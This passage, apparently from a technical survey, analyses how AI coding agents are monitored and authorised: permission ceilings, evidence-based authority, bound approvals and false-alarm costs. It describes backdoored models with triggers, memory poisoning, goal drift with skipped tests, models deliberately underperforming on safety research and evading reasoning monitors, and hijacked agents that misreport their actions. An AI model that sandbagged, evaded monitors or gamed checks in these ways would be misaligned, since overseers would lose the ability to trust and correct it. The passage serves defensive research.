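Some attacks do nothing at first. Suppose someone has trained a backdoor into the model behind the coding agent, so that it behaves normally until it sees the name of the release branch and then adds malicious code. Before that trigger, its actions follow the same distribution as those of a clean model. For any detector that looks only at behaviour,

P(alarm | backdoored, before trigger) = P(alarm | clean)

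As with two identical copies of an agent, watching for longer won't help. Neither will collecting a baseline from the agent's early sessions, because the backdoored model was already running then. The company could rehearse likely triggers, for example by having the agent push to a copy of the release branch, but it can't try every word, date or filename an attacker might have chosen.

The backdoor can also sit in the agent's memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document found in a routine web search could alter an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. It also cites an attack called MINJA that planted such memories through ordinary queries, with a 98.2% success rate. The company can inspect stored notes and record where each one came from, which is much harder to do with a model's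 weights.

Once the trigger appears, a judge may still detect that the action doesn't fit the developer's request, but by then it has only one chance to block the action. Little is known about how well current monitors would do. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks that last across sessions or wait for a trigger.

### Measuring drift

A drifting agent changes a little at each step, so comparing its behaviour with the previous ten minutes will show almost no change. If the baseline keeps updating, it will follow the drift. Frog-boiling attacks exploit the same weakness in typing checks. A fixed baseline avoids this but has to allow for the agent's normal variation.

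Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, deals with normal variation by running the same tasks many times. The method turns each run into a short list of features, such as which tools the agent used, and compares the averages of old and new runs with a standard statistical test, Hotelling's T²:

T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] (x̄₁ − x̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of old and new runs, x̄₁ and x̄₂ are their average features, and S describes how the features normally vary together. Apart from the first factor, this is the same kind of distance that LIDAR uses to recognise models. That factor grows with the number of runs, so more runs make smaller changes detectable. Suppose one feature has shifted by half its usual variation. T² is then about 1.25 with ten runs on each side and about 12.5 with 100. Chance alone produces a value above roughly 4 one time in twenty, so only the larger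 test detects the shift.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, this comparison had an 86% chance of detecting changes that pass-or-fail tests missed entirely. A company could use it to check whether last night's model update changed its agent. It would not reveal that the coding agent, four hours into a difficult repair, has started skipping tests, because that drift comes from context built up during the session, and a fresh run starts without it.

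In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied drift within a session by giving agents a goal in their standing instructions and then placing them in situations that favoured a competing goal. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the hardest setting. Drift was linked to a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context as it got longer. An agent that has loosened three tests may therefore be more likely to loosen a fourth.

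These models are now old, but newer ones work for much longer and have more time to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from these failures and began monitoring whole sessions, not just single actions.

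A judge that always compares actions with the original request has an advantage in detecting gradual drift, because the request stays fixed. If the request was to repair one test, the judge could flag skipping related tests as outside it. But the judge can only flag actions it checks, and skipping a test is usually an edit inside the project, which Anthropic's system allows without checking.

### When the agent stops trying

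Monitoring for forbidden actions can also miss an agent that simply does worse work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes one of the company's models that made less effort when the work was framed as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the change.

OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, although mainly in tests where they were instructed to do so.

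An agent can hold back without any attacker or extra permissions. If it does so by abandoning a solution, a judge reviewing one action at a time would have little reason to object, because honest agents also abandon solutions that look unpromising. A developer who watches one agent attempt one repair can't tell how much better it would have done with a different description of the job.

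## Which changes should suspend an agent's permissions?

Monitors miss some hijackings and raise many alarms about harmless work. The developer in the coding example could instead decide at the start which changes the agent's permissions should survive, and set a limit on what the agent may do, whatever happens to it. Zhang and Zhang formalise this idea in a model that separates whether a grant is still valid from how much of it should be active, and puts a fixed limit on both.

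### A list of permitted changes and a ceiling

In this model, the user issues a grant with a fixed effect ceiling, B, which is the largest set of effects the agent may ever produce under that grant. Each effect, such as "update the release branch", has a type and a resource. The user also chooses which part of the ceiling is active at first and writes a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change after which the grant can remain valid.

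Suppose the developer's ceiling allows the agent to read the repository, edit a scratch branch, run tests on the company's machine and push to the release branch. Only the first three permissions are active at the start. The envelope covers revised plans, ordinary notes, minor harness updates and the move from testing to release, but not a new model provider or any new tool with network access.

A monitor outside the agent's control enforces both parts. If it observes a change that the envelope doesn't cover, it suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action would be harmless. Otherwise the grant continues, and the software running the agent can propose a new set of active permissions. The monitor always accepts a smaller set. A proposal that adds any permission, even while dropping others, needs whatever evidence the grant specified in advance. The monitor then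 applies what Zhang and Zhang call a clamp:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the two sets. If the harness proposes sending test results to an outside server, the clamp removes that permission because it isn't in B. Pushing to the release branch is in B, so the clamp keeps that permission, but the monitor will have accepted the proposal only if it came with the required evidence, such as the developer's fresh approval. Nothing that happens during the task can enlarge B. The developer would have to issue a new grant to do that.

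Several familiar policies are extreme versions of this model. An ordinary session token stays valid however the agent changes, while a grant tied to an exact hash of the agent's state becomes invalid after any change to that state. Asking the user to confirm every action requires a new decision each time.

An agent can often produce the evidence used to expand its authority. For example, an agent that has started skipping difficult tests will have an excellent test record. Zhang and Zhang accept such records for deciding how much authority to activate below the ceiling, since they may indicate reliability, but not as protection against an attacker. That protection requires evidence the agent can't produce with the permissions it already has, such as an independent audit or a person's signature. Zhang and Zhang also warn that evidence accumulates during a session, so active authority tends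 to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Dropping unused permissions after a certain number of steps would counter this, although an agent could regain them the same way it earned them.

### Why a change cannot extend the agent's reach

The central result is that no change to the agent can produce an effect outside the ceiling. Let Req(a) be the set of effects that the monitor takes action a to be requesting, and Eff(S, a) the set that actually occurs when an agent in state S carries it out. The proof is one line:

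Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

Here P is the active authority and ⊆ means "fits inside". The first step assumes that the monitor's account of an action includes everything the action will do. The middle step holds because the monitor allows an action only if P covers everything the action requests. The last step follows from the clamp. If all three hold for every action, they hold no matter how often the agent changes between actions.

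The proof also assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that the agent cannot alter the monitor, and that any authority the agent gives a sub-agent stays within a limit the user set. In the fuller version of the proof, each action must be justified by a single grant, because two narrow grants used together might permit something that neither was meant to allow.

The assumption about Req(a) is probably the hardest to satisfy. The command "Run the test script" gives little information about what the script does. Per-action permission checks are meant to address this problem, and Zhou and Zhang survey many of them. Progent compares each tool call and its arguments with a policy. ToolFence also checks where sensitive values came from, so it could distinguish an address in the developer's request from one in a file. AC4A translates an application's operations into the permissions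 they require.

Other systems work closer to where an agent's actions take effect. AgentBound confines the processes that run an agent's tools, and ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests. ZTAC identifies the object a request refers to before deciding whether to allow it, then checks that the operation reaches that same object. For the coding agent, the simplest measure may be to run tests in an environment with no outside connection. The monitor then doesn't have to predict what the script will do, because the script can't send data out.

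Passing a check at one boundary doesn't authorise an agent to cross the next. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone, or even to pass it to a hosted service for processing.

### Applying the model to the coding agent

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes a monitor should look for into six overlapping classes. The examples below apply them to the coding agent.

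| Class | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The provider announces a new model, or the agent saves a rule for later use | Continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Capability | A networked test routine replaces the local one | Work out again what the tools can do, then reduce authority or request a new grant |
| Delegation | The agent starts a sub-agent to prepare the release | Give the sub-agent only what its subtask needs |
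| Task or phase | Work moves from testing to release | Require approval for the new phase |
| Trust context | Text from a repository file becomes a lasting instruction | Record its source, limit what the agent stores and review before any serious action |
| Enforcement | The agent gains the ability to edit the rules for approving releases | Stop, and allow such changes only by a route the agent can't use |

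The envelope covers the move to deployment, so the grant remains valid. The harness proposes adding permission to push to the release branch, and the monitor waits for the developer's approval. After the push, the harness can propose dropping that permission. If the developer had left the release branch out of the ceiling, approval under the existing grant wouldn't be enough, and the agent would have to request a new grant.

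The monitor does, however, suspend the grant for the networked test routine, because it is a new tool with network access, which this envelope excludes. Even under a wider envelope, the agent couldn't use the routine because the ceiling doesn't allow it to send data out. It would have to return to the local tests or ask for more authority. This is safe but could be annoying if the routine were harmless. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing a ceiling, and they acknowledge that a low one interrupts useful work while a high one gives little protection.

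Some of the changes discussed earlier fit the model less well. Token theft doesn't change the agent, and the ceiling restrains a thief only if the thief's requests also pass through the monitor. A brief hijacking may not count as a change either. In this model, text the agent reads doesn't affect the grant unless it enters the agent's lasting state, such as its memory or a reusable skill. A planted comment that prompts one upload might therefore leave the grant valid. The ceiling would still block the upload here, because it doesn't include permission to send data out.

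Gradual drift is difficult for a similar reason. An agent that loosens one test after another is making permitted edits to a permitted branch, and no single edit exceeds the envelope. Permitted changes can also cause problems in combination. Zhang and Zhang give the example of adding a software dependency and then editing a configuration file, which together open a network connection that neither would open alone. They describe such combinations as the main problem their model leaves unsolved.

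### Authority that depends on evidence

An envelope lists acceptable changes, but someone still has to decide how much authority a changed agent should have. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating that authority from evidence. The evidence supports claims about the agent, and an organisation's policy determines how much authority those claims justify, up to a ceiling that the user or organisation has declared. Shajari credits Zhang and Zhang with the ceiling and with using evidence to expand authority beneath it.

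Evidence about an agent is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired, and applicable if the conditions under which it was obtained still hold. Suppose a test report shows that the approved model repairs code reliably, so the company's policy lets the agent work unattended. If the provider announces a new model, the report is still genuine, but it describes the old model and no longer supports the claim of reliability. The policy might then restrict the agent to proposing repairs until someone tests the new model.

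An agent's authority can shrink even if the agent stays the same. For example, if a trading agent was tested in calm markets and prices then become volatile, those tests are no longer good evidence of how it will perform.

Recalculating an agent's authority isn't enough if earlier approvals remain usable. The system therefore increases a version number, which Shajari calls an authority epoch, each time the agent's authority changes. It attaches the current number to each action it approves, and the enforcement point compares that number with the latest one just before the action takes effect.

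Shajari illustrates this with a queued trading order. The example gives no amounts, so suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000 under version 41.

1. The system approves an order for $8,000 under version 41, and the order enters a queue.
2. New evidence reduces the agent's limit to $1,000, so the version becomes 42.
3. A worker program takes the order from the queue and tries to submit it.
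4. The enforcement point finds that 41 doesn't match 42 and refuses the order.
5. If the policy allows another attempt, the order goes through the whole authorisation process again. It now fails because $8,000 is above the limit.

Nobody edited the policy in this example, so a system that withdrew approvals only after a policy edit could have let the order through. But the check is crude, because it would also refuse a $500 order approved under version 41 and require a new decision, even though the new limit allows that order. The prototype keeps one version number for all of an agent's authority, so reducing one permission cancels pending actions that rely on others.

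Approval for a single action can lapse while the agent's general authority stays the same. For example, an $8,000 order might need clearance from a compliance officer, who grants it and then withdraws it. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases but has not implemented it. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem when a recipient's details change while a message is waiting to be sent.

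If the worker checks the version and then contacts an outside broker, the agent's authority could shrink after the check but before the broker accepts the order. To prevent this, the broker would have to check the version and accept the order in a single step. For the coding agent, the code host would have to check the version and update the release branch in a single step, and a company that rents its code host can't add that feature itself. Once an outside service has irrevocably accepted an action, a new version number can't undo it.

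### Tests in one trading system

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading project and ran six kinds of test.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts a trade in options and another action that nobody has authorised | The system refuses both |
| A different model replaces the tested one | The agent's authority shrinks |
| The market becomes unfamiliar, then returns to normal | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stops, then authority recovers |
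| Two policies receive the same evidence | One sets a limit of $1,000 with no live trading, the other $5,000 with live trading |
| Somebody changes the colour theme of a dashboard | Authority and version stay the same |
| An action approved under version 1 arrives under version 2 | The gateway refuses it before contacting the broker |

These tests show that the prototype follows its declared rules, including by ignoring a change that has no bearing on authority, but not that the rules are good. The two policies set very different limits from the same evidence, and the tests don't show which would have prevented more losses.

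The test of an outdated approval also covers less than the queue example. The broker was simulated, and the old approval went directly to a local gateway, not through a queue. Shajari did not test an outside broker that checks the version itself, or any domain other than trading.

The tests also do not address how to detect a change. Shajari specified in advance which evidence depended on which conditions, then altered one of those conditions. In practice, a provider could substitute a model without telling anyone.

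### When nobody sees the change

If the provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model, Zhang and Zhang's monitor isn't notified and leaves the grant in force. In Shajari's system, the test report still appears to apply and the version stays at 41. Shajari acknowledges that a version check can't detect a change the system hasn't observed, and Zhang and Zhang list hidden changes by providers among their open problems. A behavioural test such as LIDAR could detect the substitution, but only as reliably as it identifies the model.

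This is a serious objection to any rule about changes, but the ceiling still holds. Zhang and Zhang's proof allows for a hostile model, so replacing the approved model with a worse one breaks none of its assumptions. As long as the tools and the monitor work as before, the new model can cause only effects that were already within the agent's authority.

An unseen change to a tool is more dangerous. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which a harness reloads its configuration without informing the monitor and gains a service with network access. The agent then runs its tests in a way that sends the output to that service. The monitor applies its rules correctly but to an outdated description of the tools, so it treats the request as a local test, which the grant allows, and lets it through. Data leaves the machine even though the ceiling forbids it, and the agent can repeat this any number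 of times.

This is fairly good news for the company in the example, because it runs the harness and local tools and can block their outside connections. But it has no such control over tools that other companies host.

An agent can still do harm even if the ceiling holds. A weaker or hijacked model could delete work on the scratch branch, or write a subtle security flaw into the repair that the developer then releases. If the release push is active, the model could send that flaw to customers itself. Zhang and Zhang's detailed version of a grant can include a limit on the number of actions. This would reduce some of the damage, but a single bad release may still cause serious harm.

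Permitted effects can also leak information when combined, as with the token that let an agent both read documents and send email. Zhang and Zhang note that their theorem covers effects but not the flow of information between them, so preventing these leaks requires a separate system that tracks where data goes.

The developer should therefore limit the agent's maximum permissions and make the most consequential actions depend on something outside the agent's control. Fresh approval from a person helps partly because it can work even when nobody has noticed that the model changed. The developer can refuse a bad release whichever model produced it.

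### What the developer needs to see

Agents often ask for approval in ways that give little protection. If the coding agent has been hijacked and asks "The tests pass, shall I release?" in its own chat window, it controls both the wording of the question and the channel for the answer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. It cites a study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation of a destructive reset, but got both confirmations from the unauthorised person who had requested the reset.

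Their second condition comes from online payments. European rules require a payment code to be tied to the amount and the recipient that the payer sees, so that nobody can use the code for a different payment. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same principle to agents in a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up). If the coding agent wanted to push its repair to the release branch, ASU would work as follows:

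1. The agent sends the proposed push to a gateway on a separate machine.
2. The gateway converts it into a standard description of the tool, the target and every argument, then computes a hash of that description.
3. The gateway stores the description and shows the developer an approval card on a phone.
4. If the developer approves, the phone signs a message containing the hash, an approval number and a one-time value. It signs with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the developer has registered with the gateway.
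5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and carries out the stored action.

If the agent sends different arguments after the developer has approved, their hash won't match and the gateway rejects them. The gateway runs its own stored copy, so the agent can't swap in another action.

The card has to come from the stored description, not from the agent's account of it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a hidden second recipient. The agent's summary lists only the boss. ASU's card lists both recipients in its title and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. It also shows invisible characters and displays values exactly as the system will use them.

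For a release, the card would need to show the repository, the branch and the exact version of the code. The code's hash ties the approval to that version, but a person can't judge a release from a hash, so the developer would also need a readable list of the changes, ideally with any loosened or skipped tests near the top.

### Does binding the approval help?

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU with simulated people and with language models acting as approvers, so the results don't show how often real people would catch an attack. In these tests, attackers who changed the action after approval, or reused an old approval, succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session instead of a particular action, but never against ASU.

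Trusted cards greatly reduced successful attacks when the agent lied about its next action. In tests based on AgentDojo, a simulated approver compared the displayed action with the task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% of the time with ASU's card. The attacks that still succeeded with the card all used actions that the policy allowed without approval. When the simulated approver instead believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, the success rate with ASU's card was also 54%. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

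The trusted card also raised the share of attacks that fifteen current language models refused, from 30% with only the agent's description to 98%. With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text such as "<report placeholder>" instead of real message contents. Excluding those refusals would reduce the rate to about 2%.

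Kodathala and colleagues also used a proof tool called Tamarin to show that ASU carries out only actions the person approved. The proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the device's owner can register the first passkey, and that the approval page shows the action being signed. The last assumption matters because a passkey device doesn't display what it signs, so a page could show one action and obtain a signature for another.

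Using a second device made no measurable difference compared with showing the trusted card on the agent's own machine. However, the experiments never compromised that machine's display, and protecting against that is the main reason to use a phone. The phone's signature also gives an investigator a record to check later.

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten common tools for building agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. For eight of the tools, they could measure whether the action that ran was the one approved. Three passed, one passed in part, and the other four let someone change the action after approval. A developer can fix some of these problems by adding a gateway, but the pause for approval that these tools provide by default isn't enough.

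Approval is also vulnerable to fatigue. Even with ASU's limits on repeated requests, a compromised agent that kept sending requests succeeded in 45–60% of trials against a simulated person. Approval also can't stop anything that the policy allows without asking. For example, an agent could divide a large payment into small ones that each fall below the approval threshold. ASU blocked this only when it also limited the total over a period of time.

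An approval can also become outdated before the agent uses it. If the developer approves a release and the agent's authority shrinks five minutes later, the signature will still be genuine. ASU's approvals expire and work only once, which limits the problem. A system could also attach Shajari's version number to the approval and refuse the release if the number had changed.

### Whose approval was it?

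A passkey signature shows that somebody used the developer's registered device. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes tying the delegation to the user's face instead. The paper's system, BIND, combines a fresh face scan with the agent's identifier and the scope of its task to make a delegation token. The agent later presents this token to an identity auditor, which holds the user's enrolled face data.

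The difficulty is that two photographs of the same person never produce exactly the same data, while cryptography usually needs an exact match. BIND solves this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some bits are wrong. A tiny example shows how it works:

1. Suppose the agent's identifier and scope are just the two bits 10. Repeating each bit three times gives 111000.
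2. The user's face scan produces 101101. BIND combines the two strings with exclusive-or, which gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. The result, 010101, goes into the delegation token.
3. The auditor's stored record of the same face is 100101, which differs from the scan in one place. Combining it with the token gives 110000.
4. The majority in each group of three gives 10, the original message.

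A different face, say 010010, would give 000111, which decodes to 01. The auditor would detect the error because the token also contains a hash of the correct message. The real system uses a much stronger code and encrypts the identifier and scope before encoding them. For a 1,024-bit message, it turns each face into 3,072 bits and can tolerate errors in about 14% of them.

In their best result, Benjamin and colleagues matched the right person 96% of the time, with no false matches, on a set of front-facing photographs called CFP-FF. The same face-recognition model and settings gave 93.3% on a second dataset, with 0.12% false matches, and 89.2% on a third, with none. Match rates fell with longer messages, to between 75.5% and 84.8% across the three datasets at 4,096 bits. The CFP-FF results all come in steps of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests about 500 comparisons of each kind. Zero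 false matches in 500 comparisons is consistent with a true false-match rate of up to about 0.6%.

These figures measure how well BIND matches photographs, not how well it resists forgery. The steps above suggest a weakness, because making a token requires some public keys and face data similar to the enrolled record. The auditor holds that record, so it could make a token that the user never authorised. With a passkey, the service that checks the signature doesn't hold the secret needed to sign. Someone with a good photograph might also be able to forge a BIND token after stealing the transformation key that BIND uses to convert a face into bits. Benjamin and colleagues say the user can't deny BIND's evidence, but they leave a rigorous security analysis for later.

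BIND also records a decision made at the start of a task or subtask. When the coding agent presents its token an hour later, the auditor compares the enrolled record with the face data captured when the developer delegated the work. By then, the developer may have gone home. A hijacked agent can present the same valid token for anything within its scope. To authorise a particular release, the scope would have to include the hash of that release, and a trusted card would have to show the developer what it contained.

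If the agent creates a sub-agent partway through the task, the sub-agent has to get its own token from the user. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring this only for critical tasks.

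## What do repeated checks cost?

Every renewal, behavioural test and approval takes time and can stop an agent that is doing what its user asked. One such mistake usually does little harm, but the mistakes add up because a long task may involve dozens of checks and nearly all tasks are legitimate.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a check wrongly rejects the real coding agent 1% of the time, and the agent faces 50 checks during a task. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so just over 39% of legitimate tasks will be stopped at least once by mistake. To bring this down to 5%, the company would need a check with a false rejection rate of about 0.1%.

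In practice, errors often cluster. For example, the check might be wrong half the time on the 2% of tasks that are unusual and never wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but only those 2% of tasks now trigger false alarms. The total number of false alarms hasn't changed, so developers with unusual tasks get about 25 each and will probably look for a way to turn the check off.

Most alarms will also be false if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers compromise one session in 10,000, and a single check per session catches 90% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 10,000 sessions, the check will raise an average of 0.9 real alarms and 100 false ones, so an analyst will review more than 100 alarms for each real one. If each session instead had 50 independent checks, each with the same 1% false-alarm rate, about 3,950 legitimate sessions would raise at least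 one alarm. Even if the checks caught the compromised session, it would be only one of about 4,000 flagged.

The table shows how the single-check result would change under other rules. The last row applies if every compromised session attempts a risky action but only a tenth of legitimate sessions do.

| Rule | Real alarms per 10,000 sessions | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
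| One check per session | 0.90 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Two checks must agree, with independent errors | 0.81 | 1 | 45% |
| Two checks must agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 0.81 | 50 | 1.6% |
| Check only sessions that attempt a risky action | 0.90 | 10 | 8% |

A second check is valuable only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is a rare measurement of this. The judge in Claude Code missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the judge's, they would have rejected about 16 of those 116. They rejected six, so having a person review the commands the judge allowed would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

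When each check is weak, pooling the scores works better than raising an alarm on any single one. For example, a behavioural score might average 0 for the approved model and 1 for a substitute, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine scores will catch only 9% of substitutes. If the company takes 16 independent scores and raises an alarm when any one crosses that threshold, it will catch 79% of substitutes but wrongly flag 15% of genuine agents. If it instead averages the 16 scores and sets a threshold for the average, it can catch 95% of substitutes while still wrongly flagging only 1% of genuine agents. But a substitute may have done a lot of work by the sixteenth score, so although pooling is a good way to detect model substitution or gradual drift, it is a poor way to stop a single bad release.

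For releases, the company can check only the risky actions. If three of the 50 actions are risky, the chance of a false alarm during the task falls from 39% to 3%. This works only if the company correctly identifies the risky actions in advance.

### The price of one check

A policy check can be very fast. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem. The monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds per check on a four-processor virtual machine, without calling a language model,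 and at that rate fifty checks would take just over a second.

The overhead of token renewal is harder to estimate. In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) timed an agent as it obtained a key, logged in to a website and retrieved its user's data. This took 127 to 140 seconds on average, but they did not time the key exchange separately. Agents that the server refused took 99 seconds without reaching the website, so the agent's own model probably accounted for most of the time.

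In Kim and Kim's example settings, a session lasts two hours for a highly trusted agent and five minutes for one with low trust. A four-hour task would need one renewal in the first case and 47 in the second. Their server gives each key to an agent only once, so the user would apparently have to start a new delegation each time. Those 47 interruptions would burden the user far more than any delay in the software.

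Hardware attestation can run when the harness starts and again at each renewal, so even a slow exchange would add little time to a four-hour task. It does require continuing staff time, because somebody has to review each new harness release and register its approved measurement.

Cryptographic proofs take longer than an ordinary policy check. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández tested a proof that a request is allowed, using 20 runs on a desktop processor. It took 62 milliseconds to prepare the inputs, 352 to generate the 805-byte proof and 309 to verify it. These times include starting the software from scratch, so a service that stayed running would probably be faster. The policy was simple, and proofs for more detailed policies would take longer to generate. At the measured speeds, one proof for a whole plan would add about 0.7 seconds, while a separate proof for each of 50 actions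 would add about 36 seconds in total. Proving less often saves time but leaves more opportunity for the agent's actions to depart from the approved plan.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the judging model may have a "small impact" on token use, cost and latency, but gives no figure. The judge keeps the cost down with a fast first stage that outputs a single token and clears most harmless actions. According to Anthropic, the slower stage examines only about one harmless action in twelve and reuses nearly all the text the first stage has already processed. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra tokens.

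The table compares these costs. A dash marks a cost that none of these studies measured separately.

| Check | Time | Computing | Staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy decision on one action | 24 ms | Four virtual processors, no model calls | Writing and updating the policy |
| Token renewal | — | — | None, unless the user has to approve it |
| Hardware attestation | — | — | Approving a measurement for each harness release |
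| Proof that a request is allowed | About 0.7 s | Desktop processor | Encoding the policy |
| Judging model | Possibly "small" | One token for most actions, more for suspicious ones | Handling repeated refusals |
| LIDAR test of the model | Six short coding tasks | Six agent runs, after 90 for enrolment | Investigating failures and enrolling new models |
| Human approval | 16–39 s once the person is looking | Very little | The same 16–39 s, plus the interruption |

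### Keeping behavioural references current

The 90 enrolment runs in the table cover one model in one harness. The company also needs references for the likely alternatives if it wants to name a substitute model. Enrolling 16 models, as Wang and colleagues did for their open-set test, takes 1,440 runs per harness. Their detector for unfamiliar models needed further calibration runs.

These references go out of date. If each of the 16 models had three new versions a year, the company would need 4,320 enrolment runs annually. A harness update that changed the agents' behaviour could mean repeating all 1,440 runs. Wang and colleagues found that nine samples per model gave 94.0% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for 15, and using nine would reduce enrolment to 54 runs per model. Testing would soon take more runs than enrolment, since ten tests a day, at six runs each, come to 21,900 runs a year.

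In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) spent $16.09 on 127 short coding sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gives a rough price of 13 cents per session. At that rate, enrolling 16 models would cost about $180, and running ten tests a day would cost about $2,800 a year. LIDAR's tasks may be shorter than these sessions, and some models are more expensive, but the computing looks affordable for most companies.

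False alarms would probably cost more. In the OpenCode harness, LIDAR failed to accept and correctly name the genuine model in 24% of open-set checks. At ten tests a day, that would mean almost 900 false alarms a year, which would take an engineer nearly 150 hours at ten minutes each. Repeating the test automatically after a failure would save some of that time if the second test often gives a different result.

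Testing whether a new model still does the job well costs more. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. At $5–15 per complex run, one round of testing across 50 scenarios costs $25,000–75,000.

A sequential test can reduce this cost by adding up the evidence after each run and stopping as soon as the total is convincing either way. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. The same reduction here would lower the bill to between $5,500 and $16,500. Those experiments used much simpler tasks, with 7,605 runs costing only $227, so the length of a company's own tasks will affect the bill more than the choice of statistical test.

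### Why people stop reading the prompts

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then reported 97% in August 2026. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because an attentive user would also accept nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were safe. The tester experiment is better evidence, because the testers accepted most of the dangerous commands too.

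Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they do read some requests. But Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users auto-approve all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience.

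Some of this may be justified trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval can also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, human review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. Of these, 80 involved users who had let the agent approve its own actions, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. For example, approving a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file.

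More informative prompts help, though they take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
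| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each kind of prompt. The volunteers also had good reason to stay alert, because every second request was unsafe. At these speeds, 50 approvals would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the last version. Three approvals with the last version would take less than two minutes, which is much easier to ask of a developer several times a day.

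Reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
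|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 129 s, including setup | 39.6% |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, so every failure in the second row happened because a person clicked "allow". With standing rules, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

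Yan recruited some of the group with standing rules later, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many users would welcome. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that users who see fewer prompts will examine each one more closely.

### How often the replacement is wrong

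In Anthropic's own tests, the judge had a wrong-block rate of 0.4% and missed 17% of real oversteps. Ji and colleagues tested the judge independently on much harder material. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services and remove stored files. Many were vague, and permitted and forbidden targets had similar names. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague had a job with nearly the same label.

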